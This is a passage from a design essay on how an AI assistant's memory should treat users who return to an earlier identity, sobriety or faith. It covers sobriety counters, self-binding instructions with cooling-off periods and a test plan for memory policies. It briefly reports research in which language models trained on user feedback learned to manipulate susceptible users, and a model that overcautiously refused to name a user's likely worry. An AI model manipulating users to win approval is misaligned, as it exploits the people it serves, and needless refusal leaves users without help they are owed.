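Jo's reminder stays active because it depends on her treatment, not her name. Wang and colleagues included a similar trap in every case, a memory that resembled the outdated one but didn't depend on it. Their system left these memories unchanged. Jo might continue testosterone, stop it, or reduce it with her doctor. If the assistant silently deleted the reminder, she could miss doses without deciding to.

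The assistant shouldn't respond to Jo's one-sentence request by asking about all of this at once. It should ask promptly about anything that takes effect without her involvement or that other people will see, such as the signature. It can ask about the rest when a task requires it.

### Offering old settings instead of restoring them

People often return to a different version of their earlier life, so bringing back everything from before the transition may not help them. Jo's signature from 2023 gives a job she has since left. Peter may have joined a parish with Mass on Saturday evenings. Nadia is drinking again but hasn't asked for encouragement, so restoring her old settings could harm her if, before May 2024, the assistant suggested a wine with dinner and told her about offers at a wine shop.

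The assistant can therefore offer to restore old settings. In PACMI's terms, a return could move a setting from "historical only" to "needs verification", but only the user could make it active. A designer would have to add this step, because each of Wang and colleagues' cases contained a single change and nobody went back. When Peter asks for dinner ideas on a Friday, the assistant can ask whether to leave out meat. If he says no, it shouldn't ask again the following week.

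Some users will want everything back and find these questions tiresome. Masrani, Hodgins and colleagues (2026), in *Designing mHealth Apps for Substance Use Recovery Through Real-World Co-Design and Deployment*, found that people who tried a recovery app with few preset choices were similarly divided. Some liked being in control, but one called it a "free-for-all" and wanted more guidance. A settings page could list the old settings and let the user restore any or all of them.

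### How one drink can come to feel like total failure

Nadia's sobriety date needs particular care because the assistant may use it to show her a daily count of sober days, and how that count changes after one drink could affect whether she has another.

The concern comes from the abstinence violation effect, the guilt and loss of resolve that can follow a lapse, which the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon set out in 1985. *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) explains that the effect depends largely on what the person blames for the lapse. If Nadia decides that she has no willpower and never will, she may drink more to escape the guilt. If she decides that she wasn't ready for a dinner with free wine, she can prepare for the next one. A counter that drops from 887 to 0 presents the lapse as having cancelled all her earlier gains. *PATH-G*, a treatment protocol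 for gambling disorder, describes the abstinence violation effect as this same belief.

#### The evidence for and against

The reaction is well documented. In *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations*, Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues had 105 people trying to quit smoking record their feelings within minutes of a first lapse. Their mood and confidence fell, and they felt guilty and discouraged. *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* describes two studies that found a similar pattern in dieters.

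It is less clear that the reaction leads to relapse, because many studies questioned people after they had relapsed or recovered. Kirchner (2008), in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, points out that people who know they relapsed may infer that they felt weak and guilty at the time.

Studies that record reactions as they happen have had mixed results on how feelings about a lapse affect what people do next. Hendershot and colleagues describe research in which social drinkers who broke their own limits went on to drink more if they were more distressed about it. Among smokers, lower confidence in the days after a lapse predicted relapse. But *Affective and behavioral reactions to the violation of limits on alcohol consumption* reports an experiment that led some men to drink more beer than they had planned, and those who felt bad about it ordered fewer shots in a whiskey tasting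 afterwards.

Kirchner used electronic diaries to follow 203 smokers through repeated lapses. Their reactions to the first lapse did not predict who would relapse. After later lapses, people with more confidence took longer to lapse again, and people whose mood was worsening lapsed sooner, as the theory predicts. But more self-blame and rising guilt were also associated with a slower return to smoking, contrary to the theory. All these effects were small. The hazard ratio was 0.95 for confidence and 1.05 for worsening mood, where 1 means no difference.

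Smokers may differ from drinkers, but the evidence favours protecting Nadia's confidence over trying to talk her out of regret. The assistant can record the drink plainly. *Rethinking success in public health education and promotion* cites studies of dieting and other lapses in which people who didn't condemn themselves were more likely to resume the healthy behaviour. This is some evidence against the worry a designer might have that a gentle response gives her permission to drink again.

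### What a sobriety counter should show

Of the 161 recovery apps examined in *What smartphone apps exist to support recovery from opioid use disorder?*, 75 tracked figures such as days sober or money saved, but only five gave advice on dealing with a relapse.

Users respond differently to sobriety counters. In interviews for *The Cultural Adaption of a Sobriety Support App*, a study with Alaska Native and American Indian people, patients said that seeing how far they had come could motivate them, while a treatment provider worried that some would see evidence of failure. People in recovery told Masrani and colleagues that trackers which reset and erase past data after a relapse were demoralising. Reaching a month on a sobriety counter made another person want to celebrate by partying.

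For *Support after return to alcohol use* (2024), Lang, Weisel and colleagues interviewed ten people who drank again while using an app with a daily abstinence tracker. Seven said their motivation to abstain had increased afterwards. However, the researchers invited only people who had reopened the app after reporting a drink, so they would have missed anyone who stopped using it at that point.

Consumer research suggests why a counter's design might matter. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2023) found that a broken streak affected people's later choices more when they blamed themselves for the break, and less when they could "repair" it. In an anecdote from the University of Delaware, a man lost interest in an activity because he had forgotten to track it the week before. Forgetting to log an activity is much less serious than drinking after two years sober, so this evidence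 is only indirect.

None of these studies randomly assigned people in recovery to different counters, so the choice of counter has to depend partly on what each counter would show. Suppose Nadia's work dinner was on 16 October 2026, after 887 sober days. By the end of November she has drunk on 20 days, including 10 of the last 14 and the last day of the month.

| Counter | Morning of 17 October | Morning of 1 December |
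|---|---|---|
| Resets to zero | 0 days | 0 days |
| Total of sober days | 887 days | 913 days |
| Sober days in the last 14 | 13 | 4 |

The resetting counter shows the same number after one drink in more than two years as after weeks of frequent drinking. It also makes the second drink seem harmless, since the number can't go any lower. Still, it is simple, and not wanting to lose a long streak may help some people refuse the first drink. Many recovery groups count continuous sobriety, so Nadia may want a number that matches the one she gives at meetings.

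The total preserves what she achieved, but it rises by 26 days during her relapse. A user who saw only the total could believe that things were going well. Showing recent days beside it corrects this, so displaying both is a reasonable default.

Masrani and colleagues added a similar feature to their app. It asks users whether they met a goal, accepts "somewhat" as an answer, and displays successful and unsuccessful days together over 30 or 90 days. It was the most popular of the three they added, but the six-week trial had only 24 active users and wasn't designed to show whether the feature reduced drinking.

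Nadia should be able to choose any of these displays, or none. The system can make this easy by storing individual days and calculating the count from them, so that a reset changes what she sees without erasing any data. It should store days she hasn't reported as unknown, because she may not have been sober on them. If she decides to cut down instead of abstaining, as 17 of the 53 people in Masrani and colleagues' trial were trying to do, the system can count the days she stays within her limit.

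She may not want to discuss counting methods on the morning after the dinner. The assistant can hide the day count and pause any milestone messages until she brings up the count. Otherwise, on 28 October, twelve days after she drank, she could get an automatic message congratulating her on 900 sober days.

### Which name to use for past events

The assistant usually addresses Jo as "you", so it seldom has to choose a name for her when discussing 2025. When it writes about her in the third person, it should use her current name throughout, as in "Joanna ran her first half-marathon in 2025". Switching to "Jonah" for those years would bring back a name she has just asked it to stop using. But Jo may feel that Jonah ran that race, so before writing a longer account the assistant should ask which name and pronoun she wants for that period.

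The rule is different for documents because they have to match other records. If Jo's passport still has the name Jonah, an airline could refuse to let her board with a ticket in the name of Joanna. The assistant should explain this, put the passport name on the booking, and continue to call her Joanna. When quoting an old letter, it should also leave the signature unchanged.

For Peter and Nadia, the difficulty is how to describe the years before they went back. "When you weren't going to Mass" and "while you weren't drinking" are factual descriptions, but "when you'd lost your way" and "when you were well" add a judgment of those years.

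### When to mention a memory at all

An accurate memory can still be unwelcome. One companion user in *Before Bringing It Up* described happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink, and the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things. The user complained, "He does not respect my current choice." But users were also disappointed when a companion ignored something they had deliberately told it.

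The researchers drew five checks from these interviews. The assistant considers whether the memory is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits this use, whether it would improve the answer, whether there is a reason to raise it now, and whether it supports the conclusion it wants to draw. The assistant can then ignore the memory, use it silently, mention it, or ask the user first.

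If Peter wants help understanding a Gospel reading, the assistant can ignore his years of unbelief. It can use Jo's current name without announcing that it remembered. If Nadia is nervous about a party on Friday, it can ask, "I have some notes from before that might help with Friday. Would you like them?" This doesn't reveal that the notes are about drinking.

Two language models compared 400 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written using this procedure and the other using simpler instructions. One model preferred the procedure in 36.5 percent of pairs and the simpler instructions in 21.3 percent. The other preferred the procedure in 50.8 percent and the simpler instructions in 28.0 percent. The rest were ties. No companion users judged the answers, so the results are only weak evidence of what people would prefer.

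The procedure could also make a model too cautious. In one case a user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the model refused to guess although it knew of two likely worries. Both judges preferred the answer that named the two worries. Similarly, if Jo asks for the name of the café she liked last year, the assistant should tell her, even though she was living as Jonah when she went there.

### Keeping medical facts apart from labels

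A change of label should never alter a medical record. If "Jonah" and "took testosterone from 2024" are in the same summary, sealing the summary to hide the name would also hide the drug. The system should store treatments, doses and dates separately, without the name "Jonah" or "Jo". It should also record body parts separately from gender labels. Jo's need for cervical screening depends on whether she has a cervix, and a reminder linked to "male" or "female" could disappear when she changes how she describes herself.

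For Nadia, the assistant needs to know how much she drinks and when she last drank, whether she calls herself sober, an alcoholic or neither. People who have been drinking heavily every day can have seizures if they stop suddenly. If she says she is stopping tonight, the assistant should ask how much she has been drinking and, if it is a lot, recommend that she get medical advice before she stops.

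### A good and a bad reply for each user

Suppose Peter mentions that he is Catholic again and asks for ideas for Friday's dinner. Jo asks the assistant to call her Joanna again and to answer an email from her colleague Sam. The morning after the work dinner, Nadia writes that she drank wine and says she has thrown away more than two years of sobriety.

| User | Bad reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
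| Peter | "Welcome home! I've put back your Friday fasting and blocked out Sunday mornings for Mass." | "Thanks for telling me. Would you like Friday's dinner without meat, or doesn't it matter?" |
| Jo | "Of course, Joanna. I'm sorry your transition didn't work out. I've cancelled your testosterone reminders." | "Sure, Joanna. Here's a draft for Sam. Your email signature still has your previous name. Should I change it?" |
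| Nadia | "I'm sorry you've relapsed. Your counter is back to 0, but don't give up!" | "That sounds like a rough morning. You had 887 sober days before last night, and they still count. Do you want to talk about what happened?" |

In the bad reply to Peter, the assistant celebrates his return and assumes he has gone back to the same habits. In the good one, it asks only what it needs to know to suggest a dinner, and leaves his diary alone until he wants to book something on a Sunday.

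In the bad reply, the assistant assumes regret and interferes in decisions about hormones, though Jo mentioned neither. In the good reply, it uses her name, does the task, and asks about the one setting that Sam is about to see. It says "your previous name" so that "Jonah" doesn't appear on the screen. If Jo hasn't told her colleagues yet, she can leave the signature as it is.

The bad reply to Nadia calls one evening a relapse and confirms her fear that the two years are gone. Its encouragement comes too late to undo that. The good reply responds to her distress and corrects the claim that she has lost everything, without pretending the drink didn't happen. Its question could also help her work out what made the dinner difficult, which she can plan for, instead of concluding that she has no willpower.

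## When an earlier self asked to be held to a decision

The hardest case for following a user's present claim is when the user has asked the assistant in advance not to. Suppose that in July, while still sober, Nadia told her assistant, "Never help me buy alcohol, whatever I say later." In November, when she is drinking most evenings, she asks it to order two bottles of red wine.

Her July message is an advance instruction, a request about how the assistant should treat her later, even if she then objects. Ordering the wine as soon as she asks would make the instruction useless, because it only matters on nights when she wants a drink. But if the assistant refuses forever, it lets one sentence she typed in July override everything she says afterwards.

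### Why people tie their own hands

The social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from Homer's story. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas. Elster treats this as a rational plan for someone who expects to be less rational later. On his account, people bind themselves only if they change something outside their own heads, for example by giving a sister the key to the drinks cabinet rather than privately resolving to stay sober.

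One reason to do this is that preferences can reverse as a temptation gets closer. Elster draws on work by the psychologist George Ainslie, who found that people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. A simple version of the formula, with an invented rate, is:

present value = full value ÷ (1 + 0.1 × hours of delay)

Suppose a drink is worth 6 to Nadia, and a clear head ten hours after it is worth 10. Twenty hours before the drink, their present values are 2 and 2.5, so she prefers the clear head. When the glass is in front of her, they are 6 and 5, so she drinks. Her preference switches five hours before the drink, although the full values never change. If the assistant could delay the wine until six hours after her request, she would again prefer the clear head. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster lists delay among the ways people bind themselves, along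 with removing options and attaching penalties to them.

The comparison with Ulysses fits many evenings in addiction, but it doesn't cover a real change of mind. Nadia might decide one morning, after talking to her doctor, that she wants to drink moderately, whereas Ulysses never decides on reflection that he wants to steer for the rocks. The assistant is also less able to stop Nadia than the ropes were to hold Ulysses, since she can walk to a shop and buy a drink.

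Elster had described a constitution as a society binding itself, but later argued that the people who write constitutions are mostly binding others. The same objection arises when a person gives an instruction that their later self has to live under, if the two selves are different enough.

### Who can release the assistant

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

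In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well feel bound to refuse, because only the young man could release her from the promise and he is gone. The argument rests on Parfit's view that personal identity consists of connections of memory, intention and character that vary in strength. When these connections are weak, it may be more accurate to speak of successive selves than of one unchanging person.

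Parfit does not extend this to addiction. He accepts that if he asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the begging may not release the friend. His reason is that "addiction clouds judgment", and we need not suppose that a different self is begging. He adds that most people think someone of sound mind can always waive a promise made to them. By that standard, the assistant may hold Nadia to her earlier decision only while her judgment is clouded. On Pickard's view of craving, being drunk is enough to cloud it, but wanting a drink is not.

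*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) finds an inconsistency in the example. Parfit also holds that a promise made by one self cannot bind another. If the middle-aged landowner is another self, the young man had no right to give away his inheritance. Beck also points out that a man who loses his socialism keeps most of his memories and character, so he may keep some right to release his wife from her promise. After twenty years she has changed too, which weakens that promise. An assistant can change much faster than a wife, because the company may replace the model several times in a year. The commitment to Nadia therefore has to be the company's, stored with her account in words that any later model can follow.

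Ronald Dworkin defended honoring earlier wishes without dividing a person into separate selves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy every day. He asks what doctors should do if, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening condition she developed once she had dementia. Dworkin separates experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. Margo can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so he argues that her earlier decision still stands, because she lacks the capacity for autonomy needed to replace it.

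In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubts that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposes. The healthy Margo could not know what dementia would be like for her, or that she would be content. Dresser would give more weight to the woman who is alive now and enjoying herself.

Nadia differs from Margo because she will be sober again in the morning. Dworkin's argument might cover her for one drunken night, but it no longer applies once she can make a new decision. The assistant doesn't have to choose between the Nadia of July and the Nadia of Friday night, since it can wait a few hours and ask her. Proposals for self-binding in addiction often go further. Dworkin's argument would not support the contracts described in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. These would take effect when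 a person wants to give in to a craving, and others would usually enforce them even though the person is most likely legally competent.

Dresser's point about ignorance does apply to Nadia. In July, she couldn't know that she might be physically dependent on alcohol by winter, or that her sister would ask her to bring the wine for Christmas dinner.

### Weighing one self against another

Perhaps neither self should decide alone. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. He came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child, because becoming a parent might change his values. He suggests treating oneself in such cases as a collective of selves rather than as one unified person.

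Suppose July's Nadia rates the wine order at −10 and Friday's Nadia rates it at +6. She gives those two selves weights of 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for the self who will wake up on Saturday. If Saturday's rating is f, the total is:

0.2 × (−10) + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × f = 1 + 0.3f

The order is a mistake if f is below about −3.3, so the answer depends on how much Nadia will regret it, which she could usefully ask herself. An assistant that did the calculation for her would have to choose the weights and guess how much she will regret it, perhaps from what other people who relapse tend to feel. And if Nadia is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, it is unclear whether her Friday self should count as +6.

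In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in a way that a developer could train a system on. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. They represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given moment as a state, θ. Each state has its own reward function for scoring the assistant's actions, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another. The assistant's actions can also change the person's state.

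The developer must then decide whose scores to add up. In an invented example, the assistant can order wine on each of four evenings. Nadia starts sober and scores an order at −10. The first order changes her state, so that she scores every later order at +6. She scores refusals at 0 throughout.

| Preferences that count | Order on all four evenings | Refuse on all four evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: the sober Nadia scores every evening | −40 | 0 |
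| Current: Nadia scores each evening as she is at the time | −10 + 6 + 6 + 6 = +8 | 0 |
| Final: Nadia, as she ends up, scores every evening | +24 | 0 |

An assistant that maximised current preferences would therefore start her drinking, because three evenings of approval outweigh one objection. If it planned for only two evenings, it would refuse, since −10 + 6 is −4. So planning further ahead makes it behave worse here. An assistant that counted only her final preferences would ignore her first objection completely.

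Counting initial preferences avoids this, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can lock people into whatever they wanted at the start, even if they later change their minds for good reasons. In that respect it is much like a finality policy. They compared eight such rules and found that each either risked rewarding unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules permits only behaviour that the person, in every possible state, would prefer to the assistant doing nothing. Under that rule, the sober Nadia would have a permanent veto over wine. The rule would give no answer for Jo, because the assistant has to call her something and so cannot do nothing.

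Later work has shown that this danger can arise in practice. In late 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on simulated user feedback. The models learned to manipulate the users who responded well to manipulation, while behaving normally with the rest. A company that trains its assistant on user ratings should be wary of including the rating Nadia gives when her wine arrives.

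### What clinics and gambling schemes do

Some people with severe mental illness already give instructions like Nadia's. In a self-binding directive, they tell clinicians to overrule any refusal of treatment during a future episode. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought such directives were a good idea and 90 (10 percent) did not.

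Among supporters who gave reasons, 89 percent said illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking remains valid when they are unwell. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Even some supporters had practical worries, commonly that a directive would go out of date. Support may be lower among patients in general, because fewer than 6 percent of those on the list completed the survey and the question began by mentioning that some people think the idea is good. Respondents also described a sharp break between being well and being ill, whereas Nadia's change from sober to drinking may be less clear.

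Survey support for self-binding directives has not led to much use. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that very few people have completed one. The researchers interviewed 21 people, seven of whom had a directive. Interviewees valued the control a directive gives and the chance of earlier treatment, but found it hard to decide when a directive should take effect. A policy expert said that having one was enough to keep some people in voluntary treatment. The researchers recruited participants through clinicians who already used directives, and did not measure whether directives prevent harm.

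The procedure may be one reason for the low uptake. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) lists what a Dutch directive must specify: when it takes effect, what care the person wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, when the document expires, and whom to contact. The person must have their decision-making capacity assessed when they write it, and a judge must authorise any compulsory treatment based on it. Revoking a directive is as demanding as making one. In Germany, where advance directives can refuse treatment but not impose it, people can revoke them without any formality.

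Gambling schemes are simpler and far more popular. People who register with Gamstop are blocked from all licensed online gambling in Great Britain for six months, one year or five years, whichever they choose, and cannot leave early. After that, the block continues for up to seven more years unless they ask to end it and wait at least 24 hours. Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people under exclusion in July, more than half of them on five-year terms. According to the Gambling Commission, only 3.7 percent of people who had gambled in the past year used some form of self-exclusion in 2024, and 29 percent had heard of it.

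| Arrangement | How long it lasts | How to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Gamstop | Six months, one year or five years, then until the person asks | Not before the term ends, then at least 24 hours after asking |
| Spelpaus, the Swedish national scheme | One month or more, or unlimited | Not during a fixed term; after 12 months if unlimited |
| British banks' gambling blocks | Until the customer removes it | Usually 48 or 72 hours after asking |
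| Dutch self-binding directive | A period named in the document | The same conditions as for making it |

The effect of self-exclusion is harder to measure. SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025) reports an Ipsos evaluation in which 75 percent of users of GAMSTOP, the UK's online self-exclusion scheme, had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether. People who register have usually already decided to cut down or stop, so these figures don't show how much the block contributed.

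Many people also get around the blocks. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Nine percent had used the self-exclusion scheme Spelpaus, and 49 percent of those had gambled while excluded, which is easy to do on foreign websites outside the scheme. In another programme, described in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, about a third of participants returned to a venue they had excluded themselves from. Those who complied did so mainly because they feared embarrassment if staff caught them.

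Nadia's assistant can remove her quickest way to buy wine and slow her down, but it can't stop her buying it elsewhere, and she need not be embarrassed in front of it. Some people want more than that. Spelpaus users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once their exclusion ended. Fixed terms are popular, which is a good reason to offer Nadia a similar choice, even though the evidence on how much they help is weak.

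### Restricting an act and restricting an identity

If an assistant can refuse Nadia wine because she asked it to, someone could argue that it should honour other instructions like hers. In 2024 Peter might have said, "Never let me say I'm Catholic again." Jo, living as Jonah, might have said, "If I ever ask you to call me Joanna, refuse." These requests are closer to the young Russian's plea than Nadia's is, because nothing clouds Peter's or Jo's judgment when they go back.

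An obvious distinction, that Nadia restricted an act while Peter and Jo tried to restrict an identity, fails if taken literally. Every instruction restricts something the assistant does, and calling someone Joanna is an act too. People also live out their identities through acts. "Never help me find a Mass" mentions only a search, but following it would hinder Peter's return to the Church almost as much as refusing to call him Catholic.

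The distinction works better if it is based on what each instruction does. When the assistant declines to order wine, Nadia can still tell it anything about herself, including that she has changed her mind, and it will believe her. An instruction to disregard "I'm Joanna", however politely the assistant applies it, leaves no way to cancel it, because it makes the assistant disregard the only person who could.

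Waiting also affects Nadia and Jo differently. If Nadia waits a day for wine, she misses one evening's drinking, but if she goes ahead, she can't undo it. A delay wouldn't protect Jo in the same way, because if the assistant uses "Joanna" immediately and she changes her mind on Monday, she can reverse it in a sentence. Making her wait a day would mean calling her by a name she has just rejected.

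Some instructions fall in between. Peter might have asked the assistant not to help him give more than £50 to any church for a year, because he had once donated money he couldn't afford. That request concerns his religion, but it is narrow, it expires, and it leaves him free to call himself Catholic and go to Mass. The assistant can accept that request, but it should decline "never help me find a Mass", because that would keep him from practising his faith, and finding a Mass has no consequences he can't reverse.

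A request from Nadia can cross the line too. Some people in recovery regard denial as part of alcoholism, so she might say, "If I ever tell you I'm not an alcoholic, don't believe me." She could have good reasons for this, but following it would commit the assistant to her earlier account of who she really is, even though her later one could be right.

Instead, the assistant can offer to keep a note from Nadia to her later self. If the subject comes up, the assistant says once that she left a note and asks whether she wants to read it. Peter and Jo could do the same. This preserves what the earlier self wanted to say and lets the later self choose whether to read it. The assistant should not use the name "Jonah" when it offers Jo the note.

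### Setting up the instruction

In July, Nadia asked for "never". The assistant should accept the request but not the word, and ask how long she wants the rule to last and how long she should have to wait if she tries to cancel it. Suppose she chooses six months and a day. The assistant shows her this record and saves it when she agrees:

"On 6 July 2026 the user asked the assistant not to order alcohol for her or help her find any to buy until 6 January 2027, even if she asks. She can cancel with 24 hours' notice."

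The request must be explicit and come from Nadia herself. "I don't drink" is not an instruction to refuse her later, and neither is a worried email from her sister. Gamstop forbids people to register someone else without legal authority. Germany does allow relatives and gambling companies to request an exclusion, but Meyer (2025) found in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* that players themselves made 96.8 percent of the requests in 2024. If Nadia gives the instruction while drunk, the assistant can follow it that night and ask her to confirm it the next day, as it would for a cancellation.

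The rule should be narrow enough for her to predict what the assistant will refuse. It covers buying alcohol, but not talking about drinking, getting a taxi to a party, or asking how many units are in a bottle.

An expiry date limits the damage if the instruction is a mistake, and it addresses the fear among Gergel and colleagues' respondents that a directive would go out of date. The rule should end on that date unless Nadia renews it. Gamstop's exclusion continues until the person asks for it to stop, which would suit some users, but an assistant can offer a renewal in the week before expiry. Once the rule ends, the assistant should also drop the matter. For seven years after people leave Gamstop, the scheme tells gambling companies that they were once excluded, and the companies may still turn them away. Nadia's assistant has no comparable reason to treat her later orders with suspicion.

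The cooling-off period is the most important part of the rule. The same wait applies whether Nadia is drunk, craving or calm, so the assistant never has to judge her state of mind. Dutch directives depend on that judgment, which clinicians find difficult even with the patient in front of them. But the rule will sometimes delay Nadia when she is clear-headed, so she has to plan the wine for Christmas dinner a day early.

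She must always be able to cancel the arrangement, which is the main difference from Gamstop. An online casino that turns someone away withholds only gambling, but people depend on their assistants for much else, and an assistant that ignored a considered change of mind for months would serve her worse than one that asked her to wait a day. A user who wants a stricter barrier can set one up elsewhere, for instance by asking a shop to close her account.

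### Nadia's Friday night

If she cancels on a Friday night, a 24-hour wait ends on Saturday night, when she may be drinking again. The assistant should therefore ask her to confirm the next morning and, if she does, make the change once the full 24 hours have passed.

| Time | What Nadia does | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9.40 p.m. | Asks for two bottles of red wine | Says it won't order them because of the rule she set in July, and tells her how to cancel it |
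| 9.45 p.m. | "I was being dramatic. Cancel it." | Agrees to start the cancellation, and says it will check with her at 10 a.m. and that the rule could end at 9.45 p.m. on Saturday |
| 9.50 p.m. | "You're a machine. Just order it." | Repeats the time once, without arguing, and offers to help with anything else |
| 10.20 p.m. | Asks for directions to her sister's flat | Gives them |
| 11.30 p.m. | Says she bought a bottle on the way and has drunk half of it | Replies without reproach, and asks how she is feeling and how she is getting home |
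| Saturday, 10 a.m. | Sees "Do you still want to change the setting you mentioned last night?" | Keeps the rule if she says no or doesn't answer |
| 9.45 p.m. | Asks for wine again, having said yes that morning | Orders it |

The first refusal should be brief. The assistant can say, "In July you asked me not to buy alcohol for you until January, even if you asked. You can cancel that with a day's notice." It shouldn't tell Nadia that her real self wrote the rule, or ask what she would think of herself tomorrow. She knows why she made the rule, and a lecture could add to the guilt that can follow a lapse.

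The morning message doesn't mention alcohol because someone else might see her screen. If she answers yes, the assistant accepts it without asking for reasons. By Saturday evening she has asked to end the rule, waited a day and confirmed her decision in the morning. She might still be making a mistake, but she has had the pause she asked for, and nothing she said in July gives the assistant further authority over her.

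If she doesn't reply on Saturday and asks for wine again that night, the rule still applies. The assistant can offer to start a new cancellation.

### If she is in danger

The instruction limits one kind of help and must never limit any other. If Nadia, or someone using her phone, writes that she is hard to wake, breathing slowly or having a seizure, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance and stay with her. If she says she wants to hurt herself, it should ask whether she is safe right now and help her reach emergency services or a crisis line before addressing anything else. If she plans to drive after drinking, it should tell her not to and offer to book a taxi.

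The assistant should contact Nadia's sister unprompted only if Nadia arranged this beforehand. Dutch directives must name a contact person, and the assistant can invite Nadia to name one when she sets up the rule and to say when it may message that person.

Holding Nadia to the July rule could harm her if she is in alcohol withdrawal. Suppose she has been drinking heavily every day and writes on Saturday morning that her hands are shaking, she is sweating, and she needs a drink to make it stop. These can be signs of withdrawal. The assistant must not treat the rule as medical advice to stop drinking, or congratulate her on a dry morning. It should warn her about the risk of seizures and help her get urgent medical advice. If she is confused, sees things that aren't there or has a seizure, she needs an ambulance.

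Doctors can treat withdrawal with medicines, so contacting a doctor is better than ordering wine. But a clinician may tell her to keep drinking a set amount until treatment starts. If she reports that, the assistant should suspend the rule without making her wait a day or prove it. If she is lying, she gets wine a day early, but if she is telling the truth, she could have a seizure while she waits.

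## Testing a memory policy with users who go back

A designer can test a memory policy before real users depend on it by running the assistant through invented user histories and scoring its replies. Some of those histories must include a return, because if every invented user changes only once, an assistant that never recognizes a return can still get full marks.

### The histories

With A again standing for the earlier identity and B for the later one, Jo's case gives five histories:

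| History | Example | Right name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | Joanna becomes Jonah | Jonah |
| A-B-A | Jo goes back to Joanna | Joanna |
| A-B-A-B | Jo later takes the name Jonah again | Jonah |
| Partial return | Jo is Joanna with family and Jonah at work | Depends on who will read the message |
| Misleading hint, no return | Jo, living as Jonah, uploads a school certificate made out to Joanna | Jonah |

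Each history reveals faults that others miss. An assistant that always uses the first name it learned fails A-B but passes A-B-A by luck. An assistant with a finality policy that locks in "Jonah" passes A-B and A-B-A-B but fails A-B-A. An assistant that adopts the most recent name it saw passes all three but fails on the certificate. The tester should also check the name after every change, because otherwise the locked assistant passes A-B-A-B without ever having gone back to "Joanna".

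The tester then repeats the histories for sobriety and religion, with short and long gaps between the last change and the question. The tester should also vary the wording of the return. Peter can announce it ("I'm Catholic again") or take it for granted ("What should I give up for Lent, as a Catholic?"), and the assistant should accept both. A request for Mass times is only a hint, so it belongs in the last row of the table.

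In their MemConflict benchmark, Tao and colleagues found that all six memory systems they tested did worse when two conflicting statements were 20 to 25 sessions apart than when they were 5 to 10 sessions apart. Asking about a fact indirectly lowered each system's average accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. The systems also did worse with distractors, which are similar facts about other people in the user's life. A test for Jo could therefore include a colleague called Joanne.

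Five histories, three domains, two gaps and two wordings of the return would make 60 combinations, but the hint history has no return to word, which leaves 54. Ten invented users for each combination would give 540 transcripts.

### What to score

| Measure | What to count | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Current identity | Replies with the right name, pronoun or description, out of those that needed one | Bookings that must match a passport |
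| Unwanted mentions | Replies that bring up the other identity unprompted | Answers to questions about the past |
| Wrongful contradiction | Replies that dispute what the user says about who they are, or ask for proof | Asking Nadia about alcohol before she takes a sleeping pill |
| History on request | Right answers when the user asks about the earlier period | Anything the user has erased |
| Verdicts on the real self | Any statement that one identity is the real one | The user's own view, quoted when they ask for it |

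Designers should report these measures separately, because an assistant can improve on one by getting worse at another. If it erases every old record, it will make very few unwanted mentions but fail every question about the user's history.

A combined score can also hide a serious failure. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced a benchmark called Memora that scores each answer as follows:

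score = P − λ(1 − F), or zero if that is negative

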